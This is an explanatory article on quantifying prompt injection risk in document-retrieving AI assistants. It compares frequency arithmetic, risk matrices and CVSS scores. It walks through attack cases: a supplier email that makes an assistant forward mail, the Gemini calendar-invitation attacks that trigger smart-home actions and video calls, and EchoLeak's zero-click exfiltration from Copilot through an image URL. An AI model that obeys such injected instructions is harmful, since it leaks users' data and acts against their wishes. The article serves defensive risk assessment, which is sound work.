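# Estimating the probability and impact of prompt injection in AI systems that retrieve documents

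## Retrieval, prompt injection and the arithmetic of risk

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which the attacker writes text that makes the model follow instructions its operator or user did not intend. It matters most when the software fetches emails, shared files or web pages for the model to work on, because an attacker can then send a message or publish a page without needing an account on the system. To decide whether the convenience of connecting a model to such material is worth the risk, an organisation needs to estimate how often an injection will do harm and how much that harm will cost. Both can in principle be expressed as numbers, but many organisations instead use a word such as "medium", or a score that only looks like a probability.

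### From question to answer

A language model can draw only on its training and the text in its input, and a company's own files are normally in neither. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) addresses this by using software to search a collection of documents and put the best matches into the model's input before it answers.

Suppose an employee asks an office assistant what a supplier wrote about the March invoice. The software first searches a collection of documents. Typically, it has already split them into passages and computed an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. It computes an embedding for the question too and finds the nearest passages. (Some assistants search by keyword or simply open the latest email.) The software selects only a few of the best matches, so a document can sit in the collection for years without reaching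 the model. Before the model generates a response, the software pastes the selected passages into its input, next to the question and the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions.

Often the output is an answer for the employee to read. An agent is a system that runs a model repeatedly and lets it use other software. In an agent, the output may instead contain a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as send a message or look up a record. The surrounding software carries out the request, adds the result to the input and runs the model again. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) points out that such systems often assemble the input at runtime, based on the question. Nobody can therefore check the whole input in advance.

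Microsoft describes much the same order of steps for its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, and calls the fetching of relevant material "grounding". *What information does Copilot use to answer my prompt* lists emails, files, chats, meetings and the public web as possible sources. Copilot reads only data that the user already has permission to see. This limits what one employee can learn from another's files, but it doesn't restrict who wrote the text. Copilot can read a stranger's email because the user has permission to see everything in their own inbox.

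### One channel for instructions and data

The software combines the system prompt, the employee's question and the supplier's email into a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) before passing it to the model. These texts differ in position and perhaps in labelling, but they all reach the model through the same channel. NIST attributes many of the security flaws in language-model applications to this lack of separation.

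Prompt injection is related to an older flaw, SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form that expects a name or an address. Parameterised queries fix that problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never executes the text as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token from the text so far without any inherent distinction between instructions and data. Developers can mark the retrieved text as data, train the model to prioritise the system prompt, or run a detector over incoming content. David C regards all of these as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, and thinks it quite possible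 that nobody will ever fix the flaw completely. NIST is a little more reserved, but it also finds that current mitigations do not fully protect against all attack techniques.

Someone assessing the risk of SQL injection can check whether the developers applied the fix. For prompt injection, they need to estimate the proportion of harmful texts that a given model will obey in a given set-up. Defences can lower that proportion, perhaps by a lot, but an estimate of zero is not defensible. David C therefore recommends putting more of the effort into ordinary, deterministic safeguards that limit what the system can do after the model has gone wrong. For example, an assistant that cannot send email cannot forward the invoices, whatever its input contains.

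### Direct and indirect injection

Suppose the employee's assistant can both read the inbox and send messages. If the employee types a request designed to override the system prompt, perhaps to extract the developer's hidden instructions, that is direct injection. In indirect injection, the instruction arrives in retrieved content. For example, someone posing as the supplier might bury a line in an email telling the assistant to forward the employee's correspondence to an outside address. The employee then makes an ordinary request for a summary of the email, and the assistant forwards the correspondence.

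NIST distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who carries out the attack. The primary user carries out a direct attack, while a third party carries out an indirect one, often with the primary user as the victim. This distinction also affects how attempts are counted, because direct attempts come from people with accounts, whom the operator can log and ban, while indirect attempts can come from anyone able to place text where the system will fetch it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists web pages, PDFs, emails, support tickets and code repositories among the possible places. The UK government, in its *AI Insights* guidance, updated in March 2026, adds images attached to emails and warns that purely internal systems are also exposed.

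Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also observe that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. How likely the model is to follow an injected instruction is therefore a separate question from how much damage results. Changing the assistant's permissions can alter the damage without affecting that probability.

### What "risk" means

The law and the technical standards split risk in the same place. The EU's AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines it by combining two things, how probable it is that harm will occur and the severity of the harm if it does. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of an AI risk framework that the institute is now revising, has a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. What the Act calls severity, security practitioners usually call impact: the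 size of the harm if the event happens, in money or another stated unit. (A severity *score* is something else, a number that ranks how bad a flaw could be without any information on how often attackers will exploit it.)

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, a general manual for information systems that predates current AI, breaks likelihood into steps. The assessor estimates how likely it is that someone will start an attack, then how likely it is that the attack, once started, will cause harm, and combines the two. The guide ties the estimate to a time frame, such as the next six months or the next year. A usable estimate names both the event and the period, because "a 10 per cent likelihood of prompt injection" could mean that one malicious email in ten works or that a harmful event will occur in one year out of ten, and the two can differ enormously.

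The guide defines impact as the harm expected from unauthorised disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or from its loss. Injections can cause all of these. The office example involves a loss of confidentiality, but the buried line could equally have been an instruction to misreport the amount due or to stop using the search function. Expressing the total impact in money requires pricing each kind of harm, which is harder for a leaked conversation than for a misdirected payment.

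NIST uses "likelihood" more loosely than its procedure suggests. A footnote in the guide defines the term as a score that assessors assign based on evidence, experience and judgement, not as likelihood in the strict sense. The FAIR Institute's *Fixing NIST 800-30* shows what can go wrong, though the institute has an interest in the dispute because it promotes FAIR, a rival quantitative method. In one of the guide's lookup tables, a "moderate" likelihood of attack and a "very high" likelihood that an attack causes harm combine to give a "high" likelihood overall. But an attack can't cause harm unless it happens, so if the words mean the same thing throughout, the overall likelihood cannot exceed "moderate". The same limit should apply to scores on a common scale, even if they aren't strict likelihoods. Multiplying actual probabilities keeps the result within that limit, because no probability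 is greater than one.

### Three quantities that look alike

Suppose attackers send an organisation 60 malicious emails in a year, and each has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing a harmful event. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented for illustration.) The event frequency, meaning the expected number of successful, harmful injections a year, is 60 × 0.005 = 0.3, or about three a decade. The probability of at least one event in the year is about 26 per cent.

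The last figure comes from working out the chance that nothing happens. One email fails with probability 0.995, and 60 independent emails all fail with probability 0.995 multiplied by itself 60 times, which is 0.74. When each chance is small and the attempts are independent, this is very nearly e^-f, where f is the event frequency and e is about 2.718. Hence

probability of at least one event in a year = 1 - e^-f

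| Event frequency (f, a year) | Probability of at least one event in the year |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.3 | 25.9% |
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 3 | 95.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

For rare events, the expected number of events in a year nearly equals the probability of at least one, which is probably why people confuse the two. They diverge as events become more frequent. An average of one event a year still leaves a 37 per cent chance of a year with none, and raising the average from three to ten increases the probability of at least one only slightly. NIST allows for this by letting assessors use frequency when an event is almost certain to happen within the period.

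The formula is wrong when attacks succeed or fail together. Suppose that once a year an attacker sends an identical email to 200 employees, with a 1 per cent chance that the text gets past every defence and all 200 assistants obey it. The expected number of events is 2, so the formula would put the chance of at least one at 86 per cent. The true chance is 1 per cent. The expected frequency is still correct, as is any average loss calculated from it, but the organisation faces a 1 per cent chance each year of 200 incidents rather than a couple of incidents every year.

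### The chain of factors

The 0.5 per cent in the example hides several steps, and different people can measure or influence each of them. For targeted attacks, where someone plants text for a particular organisation's system to find:

event frequency = attempts a year × probability that the search retrieves the text × probability that the model obeys it × probability that no control stops the action

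With 60 attempts a year, a 50 per cent chance of retrieval, a 10 per cent chance that the model follows the injected instruction and a 10 per cent chance that no control intervenes, we again expect 0.3 events a year. A control here is anything outside the model that can stop the action, such as a block on outgoing mail to unknown addresses or a confirmation the employee has to click.

An assistant that browses the web can also run into harmful instructions that nobody aimed at its owner. For this chance exposure:

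event frequency = pages read a year × share of pages carrying a harmful instruction × probability that the model obeys it × probability that no control stops the action

This estimate needs no retrieval factor because it counts only pages that reached the model. If the assistant reads 500,000 pages a year and one in 100,000 carries a harmful instruction, it reads five such pages a year. With the same 10 per cent for each of the last two factors, that makes 0.05 events a year. The one-in-100,000 share must apply to the pages this assistant reads, which may carry harmful instructions much more or much less often than the web at large.

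The expected annual loss is the annual frequency of events multiplied by the mean loss per event. At $40,000 an event, the expected annual loss in the example is $12,000 from targeted attacks and $2,000 from chance exposure. These are long-run averages. Roughly seven years in ten would pass without any event, and in the other years each event would cost $40,000 on average. The mean loss may also be higher for targeted attacks than for chance exposure, since attackers presumably choose targets that have something worth taking.

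A planted document may stay in a shared folder and be retrieved for many questions, which gives a single attempt many chances to succeed. If the model obeys the planted instructions on 10 per cent of readings, and the readings are independent, the chance of at least one success in 30 readings is 96 per cent. An estimate must therefore either use the probability that the model obeys at least once across all the readings an attempt is likely to get, or count each reading as a separate attempt.

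### Each factor depends on the ones before it

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if each one is conditional on the earlier ones. The probability that the model follows an injected instruction must therefore be measured on texts that the search would retrieve. An attacker who shapes a passage to match likely questions may have to write the instruction differently, so a success rate from tests that place the text directly in the model's input may not apply.

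A careless estimate goes furthest wrong on the controls. Suppose a detector stops 90 per cent of a broad set of test injections. The last factor in the chain should be based on its performance against the injections that the model obeyed, which could well be the subtle ones. NIST warns that detectors based on language models may fail on the same inputs as the models they monitor. If the detector still stops 90 per cent of the test set but only 40 per cent of the injections that the model obeyed, the last factor in the example rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The event frequency then rises from 0.3 to 1.8, and the probability of at least one event in the year from 26 to 83 per cent.

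It is also easy to count a step twice. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test very close to the office example, in which the user asks an agent to summarise an email that the attacker controls. The attack succeeds only if the agent sends the user's private information to the attacker. The test puts the email in the input, so retrieval is certain, and the success rate covers both the model's decision to send the information and the sending itself. An organisation that borrowed this rate would have to multiply it by its own probability of retrieval and leave out any control that was active during the test, because the rate already reflects that control. Web surveys, retrieval experiments, red-team tests and incident records each cover a different part of the chain, and NIST cautions that measurements in a controlled setting may differ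 from the risks in operation.

Even the first factor depends on the defences. NIST calls it "threat shifting" when adversaries respond to safeguards by waiting, committing more resources, changing method or moving to an easier target. A new control might reduce the number of attempts as attackers go elsewhere, or it might leave only the determined ones, whose texts work more often. Lowering one factor while holding the rest at last year's values therefore assumes that attackers will not react.

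## The Gemini calendar-invitation study and its risk matrix

A risk matrix replaces this arithmetic with a lookup table. The assessor chooses a level of likelihood and a level of impact, and the cell where the two meet holds a label such as "medium" or "critical". Organisations use such tables for terrorism, highway construction and climate change, as Cox observed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), and several standards encourage their use. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), Nassi, Cohen and Yair used a matrix to rate prompt injection attacks on Google's Gemini-based assistants, and concluded that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk to users.

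### Attacks by invitation

The researchers attacked their own accounts on the Gemini web application, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant. In a typical attack, they sent a calendar invitation with an instruction in its title. The instruction entered the assistant's input only when the user asked about upcoming events and the assistant fetched their titles from the calendar. Often the instruction was to wait until the user typed something like "thanks" before acting. Instructions in email subject lines worked the same way.

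Nassi and colleagues used this route to delete calendar events, switch on a boiler, open the windows of a flat, send the subject of an email to an outside server and start a Zoom call that filmed the user. They count 14 demonstrated threats in all. One of these, disinformation planted in the assistant's long-term memory, comes from an earlier blog post, and they present phishing and a self-spreading worm as extensions of attacks that had worked.

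### How a threat becomes "critical"

The rating method comes from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Nassi and colleagues rate likelihood by scoring six factors from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker, and taking the mean. The table gives the two ends of each scale, the scores for a typical calendar attack as their text describes it, and the scores they expect with certain defences in place.

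| Factor | Earns 3 | Earns 0 | Typical attack | With defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Laptop or phone | Restricted tools such as spyware | 3 | 1 |
| Expertise | Layman | Several experts | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge needed | None, or public | How the assistant is built | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | Under a day | Up to a year | 3 | 0 |
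| User interaction | None | Extensive | 2 | 2 |
| **Mean** | | | **2.5** | **1.17** |

A threat with a mean below 0.6 is rated "very unlikely". Each further 0.6 raises the rating one level, so a mean of 2.4 or more is "very likely". Thirteen of the 14 threats reach that level. Phishing is rated only "likely" because the victim also has to type in a password or a card number, and that much interaction scores 0.

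For impact, the authors take the worst of four factors instead of the mean. Financial loss is minor below $100, moderate below $1,000, severe below $10,000 and critical above that. Operational, safety and privacy harm have verbal definitions. Opening the windows costs the resident nothing directly and is easy to undo, yet it rates as critical, because someone could take pictures of the resident at home. The two ratings then meet in this matrix:

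| | Negligible | Minor | Moderate | Severe | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very likely** | Low | Medium | High | Very high | Critical |
| **Likely** | Low | Medium | High | High | Very high |
| **Moderately likely** | Very low | Low | Medium | High | High |
| **Unlikely** | Very low | Very low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Very unlikely** | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

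Nassi and colleagues call this step a multiplication, although the matrix contains only words. It does behave like one. Number both sets of levels from 1 to 5, and the labels follow the product in 24 of the 25 cells: up to 3 is very low, 4 to 6 low, 8 to 10 medium, 12 to 16 high, 20 very high and 25 critical. (An unlikely threat of minor impact scores 4 but gets "very low".)

The text of the paper rates four threats critical, two very high, four high, three medium and one low, so ten of 14, or 71 per cent, are high or above. The published figure of 73 per cent matches 11 of 15, and the paper's summary table has 15 entries because it lists video streaming twice. The error is trivial, but the percentage is weak evidence anyway because it depends on which threats the researchers chose to list. If they had included three more nuisance attacks, the share would have fallen to 59 per cent, though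 users would be no safer. Nearly every threat has the same likelihood rating, so the matrix ranks them almost entirely by impact.

### Lower ratings without a retest

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google's reply, which they print in full, lists the defences the company then added or strengthened: user confirmation before sensitive actions, better detection of suspicious links, and classifiers that filter out injected instructions. Google also says it reran the paper's prompts with many variations and confirmed that the defences held, but it gives no success rates from before or after the changes.

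According to the paper's abstract, risk falls to between "very low" and "medium" after mitigation. Nassi and colleagues reached these lower ratings by rescoring the threats on paper, assuming five defences that they propose themselves, rather than by testing Google's fixes. The defences include isolating the assistant's components from one another, asking the user before acting on outside data, and comparing what the assistant does with and without that data. Nassi and colleagues reason that an attacker would then need a cluster of specialised processors, a PhD-level command of AI, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. The right-hand column of the first table shows the ratings under those assumptions, with impact unchanged. Six threats are rated medium, four low and four very low.

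The new mean of 1.17 is just below 1.2, the point at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". If preparation took weeks instead of months, that factor's score would rise by one point, the mean would be 1.33, and all six medium threats would be high again. To find out whether the defences work, an organisation would have to send the same invitations many times, with and without the defences, and count how many attacks succeed.

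### Scoring the most plausible path

In *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) do multiply likelihood by impact, scoring each from 1 to 5. They model a healthcare assistant that uses patient records and outside sources, and draw an attack tree for each of three attacker goals. An attack tree starts from the goal and branches into the steps that could lead to it, marking where one step is enough and where several must succeed together. The paper works through one goal, interfering with medical procedures, and splits it into four risks.

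| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdiagnosis of a critical illness | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Corrupted medication advice | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Unauthorised procedures | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| One patient's data affecting another's care | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Each risk's likelihood score is that of the most plausible way it could happen. For misdiagnosis, that is prompt injection, which scores 4 because it needs neither medical knowledge nor special access. Changing the model itself could cause the same misdiagnosis, but it scores only 2 or 3, so it doesn't affect the risk's likelihood score.

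This is a sensible way to find the weakest point, but it does not give the total risk. Suppose a harm can come about by five independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within a year. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41 per cent, but the score is the same as for a single route. When several steps must all succeed, the score can instead be too high, because the combination cannot be more likely than its least likely step. An unauthorised procedure typically requires both an injection, scored 4, and a fault in the component that hands out tasks, scored 2 to 3. Nagaraja and Bahsi balance the two and give the combination a 3, the highest score within this limit, which NIST's lookup table breaks. They have not yet checked their scores with clinicians or security practitioners, and list this as future work.

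### One threat, two severities

If ratings of this kind measured something stable, two established methods should mostly agree on the same threat. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) allows a comparison because it scores 52 threats to language-model systems with two methods. The first is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard 0 to 10 severity score for software flaws. The second is the Risk Rating Methodology of the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. In the OWASP method, the assessor scores eight likelihood factors and four technical impact factors from 0 to 9, averages each group, and uses cutoffs of 3 and 6 to label each average low, medium or high. A three-by-three matrix then combines the likelihood and impact labels into a severity rating.

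The two methods give different labels to 23 of the 52 threats. The OWASP label is the higher one in 17 of those cases. It is "critical" for six threats, a level that no threat reaches under CVSS. A few examples:

| Threat | CVSS 3.1 | OWASP Risk Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of users' data through the model | 3.1, low | High |
| Leaking of prompts | 3.1, low | High |
| Planting text in a retrieval collection | 4.2, medium | Medium |
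| Injection that spreads between agents | 7.5, high | Critical |
| Extraction of memorised training data | 5.3, medium | Low |

For the theft of users' data, Moia and colleagues scored the loss of confidentiality 6 out of 9 and found no loss of integrity or availability. The OWASP method also scores how hard the attacker is to trace, and this threat gets a 9 because the attacker is completely anonymous. The four scores average 3.75, a medium impact. Without the traceability score, which CVSS does not include, the other three would average 2, a low impact, and the overall severity would drop from high to medium.

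Averaging can also hide a severe harm. Extraction of memorised data gets the maximum score of 9 for confidentiality, but the other three scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the overall impact is low. Under the worst-factor rule that Nassi and colleagues use, the same scores would give the highest possible impact.

The methods score skill in opposite directions. Nassi and colleagues rate the skill an attack requires, so more skill means a lower likelihood, whereas OWASP rates the skill of the attackers, so more skill means a higher one. An attack that alters individual bits in a model's memory presumably requires specialists, yet the review gives it a 9 for skill, which raises its likelihood. Other factors, such as ease of exploitation, lower it. OWASP acknowledges years of debate about how to weight skill in a disclaimer at the top of its page.

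Moia and colleagues also noticed that an attack can get a lower severity label than another even when the product of its likelihood and impact scores is higher. An attack that stops a model from using some of its capabilities averages 5.75 on both likelihood and impact. Both scores are just below 6, so its severity is medium, although their product is 33. The theft of users' data averages 6.5 on likelihood and 3.75 on impact, which makes its severity high, although the product is only 24. They admit that their scores are partly subjective and offer them as references rather than exact measurements. They also assume that the target system has the weakness in question, so the likelihood scores don't account for the share of real systems that have it.

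### From a label to a number of events

To turn "very likely" into an expected number of events a year, a company needs a likelihood defined over a period of time, and none of the scales above specifies one. Nassi and colleagues mention months and years under "window of opportunity", but they use them to describe how often an attacker could strike rather than how often attacks happen. Their possible attackers include a burglar, a jealous spouse and an obsessive fan. A celebrity with many such fans and a person with no enemies get the same "very likely", though the number of attempts against them must differ greatly.

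The score also omits other factors in the chain, such as whether an unsolicited invitation appears in the calendar. Users can change a setting so that only invitations from known senders appear, though Nassi and colleagues argue that most people probably keep the default. Their demonstrations prove that the attacks can work, but not how often they do.

Companies that try to read a probability into the words themselves may arrive at different numbers, because people interpret such words differently. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports a study in Scotland in which professional avalanche forecasters and users of their forecasts put numbers on such terms. The two groups' averages matched well, but individual estimates varied widely. Ten of the 19 forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in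 100 would avalanche. Users' estimates for "likely" ranged from below 10 per cent to 100 per cent.

One suggested reason for the forecasters' low figures is that a 10 per cent chance of an avalanche already seems high. If security assessors think the same way, a severe consequence raises their likelihood rating as well as their impact rating, so the matrix counts it twice.

Medical terms have the same problem. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a systematic review, found that people on average took "rare" to mean a 10 per cent risk, whereas on Nagaraja and Bahsi's scale it means extremely unlikely. Official definitions also differ. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66 to 90 per cent for the European Food Safety Authority, 66 to 100 for the UN's climate panel and 60 to 90 for NATO. Publishing a definition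 may not solve the problem either, since people often ignore such guidelines, according to Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) in *Verbal probabilities*.

### A reversal with exact inputs

Agreed numbers for every level would remove the ambiguity, but not the errors that come from the bands and the multiplication. Take a matrix whose levels are all defined, with likelihood as the chance of the event in one year:

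| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below $1,000 |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $1,000 to $10,000 |
| 3 | 10% to 30% | $10,000 to $100,000 |
| 4 | 30% to 70% | $100,000 to $1 million |
| 5 | Above 70% | Above $1 million |

A 9 per cent chance of losing $900,000 scores 2 × 4 = 8. A 12 per cent chance of losing $12,000 scores 3 × 3 = 9 and ranks higher. The expected losses are $81,000 and $1,440, so the risk with the lower score has an expected loss about 56 times as large. The matrix that Nassi and colleagues use rates both risks "medium", so it doesn't rank them in the wrong order, but it also doesn't show the difference between them.

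The width of the bands is part of the problem. The cell that contains the $900,000 risk covers expected losses from $1,000 to $100,000, and the other cell covers $1,000 to $30,000. Because these ranges overlap, no pair of labels could correctly rank every risk in one cell above every risk in the other.

The other part is that 1 to 5 is an ordinal scale, which gives an order but no distances. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 3, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse. Relabelling the impact levels 1, 2, 3, 6 and 10 would preserve their order, but the two products would become 12 and 9, so the $900,000 risk would now rank first. A ranking that changes with an arbitrary choice of numerals can't be a ranking of expected losses. For the same reason, the 20 for misdiagnosis in the healthcare study doesn't mean that risk is a quarter larger than the 16 for medication advice.

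### Cox's argument

Many people assume that higher labels in a risk matrix correspond to larger risks. Cox set out to determine when this is true, and *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the result for a general audience. At a minimum, every risk with the top label should be larger than every risk with the bottom label.

Even this restricts the design. Risks on either side of the border between two cells can have almost identical probabilities and losses, so a cell with the top label cannot border one with the bottom label. Cells with a middle label have to separate them. Comparisons between adjacent labels remain unreliable in any design. In the matrix above, a 9 per cent chance of losing $1 million scores 8 and an 11 per cent chance of losing $110,000 scores 12, although the expected losses are $90,000 and $12,100 respectively.

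Risk matrices do worst when the more severe risks are also the rarer ones. If impact and likelihood rise together, the ranking is mostly right, but if one falls as the other rises, the products of the two scores cluster in the middle, and small differences in where a risk falls within its band decide the ranking. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales (2021)* repeats an example from Cox in which the matrix of a US military standard ranks two fuel leaks in the wrong order. Prompt injection may well follow this pattern, with spam common and low-impact and the theft of a whole mailbox rare and severe.

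Cox also found little rigorous research on whether matrices improve decisions at all.

### What a matrix is good for

Julian Talbot (2018), a risk practitioner, lists Cox's objections and still recommends matrices for workshops. He says they produce results in the time available, keep participants on track and bring some consistency to how risks are prioritized. They also prompt discussion, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. OWASP likewise argues that a rating system saves time and ends arguments about priorities, and that rating likelihood as low, medium or high is usually precise enough.

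The lack of incident data strengthens the case for judging likelihood by the equipment, skill and time an attack requires, which three people can do in an afternoon. Nassi and colleagues point out that few attacks of this kind had occurred in the wild, and give this as one reason the industry underrates them. An estimate based on past incidents would have been close to zero, and would have missed the warning that these attacks require so little.

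Julian Talbot also objects that critics study badly defined matrices apart from their inputs, which tells us little about how people use them. He has a point about periods and words, since a careful workshop can define both. But the inputs to the reversal above were exact, and the matrix still gave the wrong order. Instead of using a matrix, a team can multiply exact figures if it has them, or write down a range if it doesn't.

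Agreement among raters also doesn't show that a rating is right. OWASP suggests tuning the scores until the results match the ratings of a team of experts. The tuned method then matches what the experts already believed about prompt injection, so it is no more accurate than they were.

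## EchoLeak and the severity scores CVSS and AIVSS

CVSS uses a published formula, which leaves assessors less room for tuning because the same inputs always give the same severity score. In June 2025, Microsoft used CVSS to give a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot a score of 9.3, which is in the "critical" band. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, is better known as EchoLeak, the name given by Aim Labs, the security research team that discovered it. Aim Labs had built a working attack, but nobody has reported a victim.

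### An email that waited for a question

The attack started with an email sent to an employee from outside the company. The employee didn't have to open it. When the employee asked Copilot about a related subject, the search retrieved the email. The email's text got the model to pick out sensitive information from its input and put it in a web address in the answer. The employee's browser contacted that address automatically, as it would to load an image, which sent the information to the attacker.

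*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes how the author's team at Aim Labs got past several of Microsoft's defences. A classifier meant to catch injected instructions missed them because they read like instructions to the human recipient. Copilot's removal of outside links and the browser's restrictions on where images may come from also failed. The attack could take anything in the model's input, including the chat history and any files or messages the search had fetched. That is less than the whole mailbox, but the attacker could ask the model for the most sensitive item.

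An email about one subject would rarely have been retrieved, so the team wrote one that covered many. Ravia says this raised the retrieval rate, but he doesn't give the rate.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finalised the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install, according to Information Security Buzz. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Ravia, whose company sells protection against such attacks and has little reason to play them down, repeats Microsoft's assurance that no customers were affected. Outsiders can't check this because Microsoft holds the relevant logs.

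Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls EchoLeak's technique an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. In the earlier attacks he describes, the data leaves when someone clicks a link. EchoLeak needed no click, and Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, present it as the first real-world case of its kind in a production system.

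### Working out the 9.3

Microsoft's score comes from eight choices, which the company publishes as a string of abbreviations starting with AV:N, for an attack vector of "network". CVSS version 3.1 assigns a fixed weight to seven of these choices.

| Metric | Microsoft's choice | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network | The attacker can be anywhere on the internet | 0.85 |
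| Attack complexity (AC) | Low | The attack needs no unusual conditions | 0.77 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
| User interaction (UI) | None | Nobody else has to take part | 0.85 |
| Scope (S) | Changed | The harm reaches beyond the flawed component | Selects the formula |
| Confidentiality (C) | High | Serious disclosure of information | 0.56 |
| Integrity (I) | Low | Limited tampering with information | 0.22 |
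| Availability (A) | None | The service keeps running | 0 |

The formulas are in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*. The first four weights give an exploitability sub-score:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

This is the highest value the formula allows. The three kinds of harm are first combined into a single figure, 1 - (1 - 0.56) × (1 - 0.22) × (1 - 0) = 0.6568. Because the scope is "changed", the impact sub-score is then

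7.52 × (0.6568 - 0.029) - 3.25 × (0.6568 - 0.02)^15 = 4.717

The base score is 1.08 × (3.887 + 4.717) = 9.29, which CVSS rounds up to 9.3.

Microsoft's choice of "none" for user interaction is debatable, because the employee has to ask Copilot a question that retrieves the email. Microsoft presumably treated this as ordinary use rather than as taking part in the attack. Choosing "required" would have made the weight 0.62 and the score 8.2.

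Microsoft did choose "required" for another Copilot data leak a year later. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) gives that flaw a base score of 6.5, which CVSS calls medium, but rates it "Critical" on Microsoft's separate severity scale. The two ratings give different impressions of how severe the flaw is.

### A second official score

According to *Microsoft 365 Copilot Command Injection Vulnerability* (2025), NIST added its own CVSS values for EchoLeak to the US National Vulnerability Database, which it runs, on 10 July 2025. They match Microsoft's except for scope, which NIST rated "unchanged", and integrity, which it rated "none". The resulting score is 7.5, which is high rather than critical.

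Changing only the scope would raise the database's score from 7.5 to 8.6, and adding the limited loss of integrity would raise it to Microsoft's 9.3. Both changes are defensible. Copilot is the flawed component, so the scope is "changed" if the stolen data belongs to the mailbox or the file store, but an assessor could also treat all of Microsoft 365 as a single system, which would leave the scope unchanged. The email could also tell Copilot not to mention it as a source, which would be a slight loss of integrity in the answer. Two competent assessors can therefore choose different inputs and get different scores, even though the formula always gives the same score for the same inputs.

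### What exploitation and a fix do to the score

A base score can be followed by a temporal score, which takes account of things that change over time. Microsoft's temporal values for EchoLeak are E:U/RL:O/RC:C. "Unproven" exploit code has a weight of 0.91, an official fix 0.95 and a confirmed report 1.00:

9.3 × 0.91 × 0.95 × 1.00 = 8.04, rounded up to 8.1

"Unproven" means that no exploit code is available or an exploit is only theoretical. Aim Labs had a working demonstration, so "proof of concept", with a weight of 0.94, might have been a better description once the team published its account. That would have made the score 8.4. If criminals had been using a reliable attack every day, the weight would have been 1.00 and the score 8.9. Going from a theoretical attack to routine exploitation therefore changes the score by 0.8 points, less than the disagreement over scope does.

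The fix lowers the temporal score by even less, from 8.5 to 8.1. Such a small reduction makes some sense for software that customers install themselves, because many will be slow to update. But Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, which cut the expected number of EchoLeak events to roughly zero for every customer at once.

### Why severity is not probability

The *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* from FIRST, which maintains CVSS, describes the scores as measuring severity relative to other vulnerabilities. The base score assumes a reasonable worst case and stays constant over time, but the probability of an attack changes. For EchoLeak, that probability was presumably very low before anyone knew of the flaw, and it might have risen sharply if criminals had found the flaw before Microsoft fixed it. After the fix, the flaw was no longer there to exploit.

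The formula also adds exploitability to impact, whereas an expected loss multiplies frequency by impact. Suppose a flaw causes the same harm as EchoLeak, but the attacker needs physical access to the machine, administrator rights, unusual conditions and the victim's help. The exploitability sub-score falls from 3.9 to 0.2, but the base score falls by only two-fifths, to 5.4. If the sub-score measured frequency, the expected loss would fall by 94 per cent.

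An organisation can adjust the score for its own circumstances with a third set of metrics, which FIRST calls environmental. Microsoft's score of 8.1 falls to 6.6 for a company with little need for confidentiality and rises to 8.7 for one with a high need. This adjustment is useful because it reflects the value of the data, but it doesn't express that value in money or account for how many people want to attack the company.

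The 9.3 score doesn't give any of the factors in the chain for event frequency. It doesn't include the number of malicious emails a year, and the four exploitability metrics don't record how often the search retrieves such an email or how often the model follows its instructions. If a model update cut that last rate from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, the number of events would fall by nine-tenths, but an assessor could reasonably leave all eight metric values unchanged.

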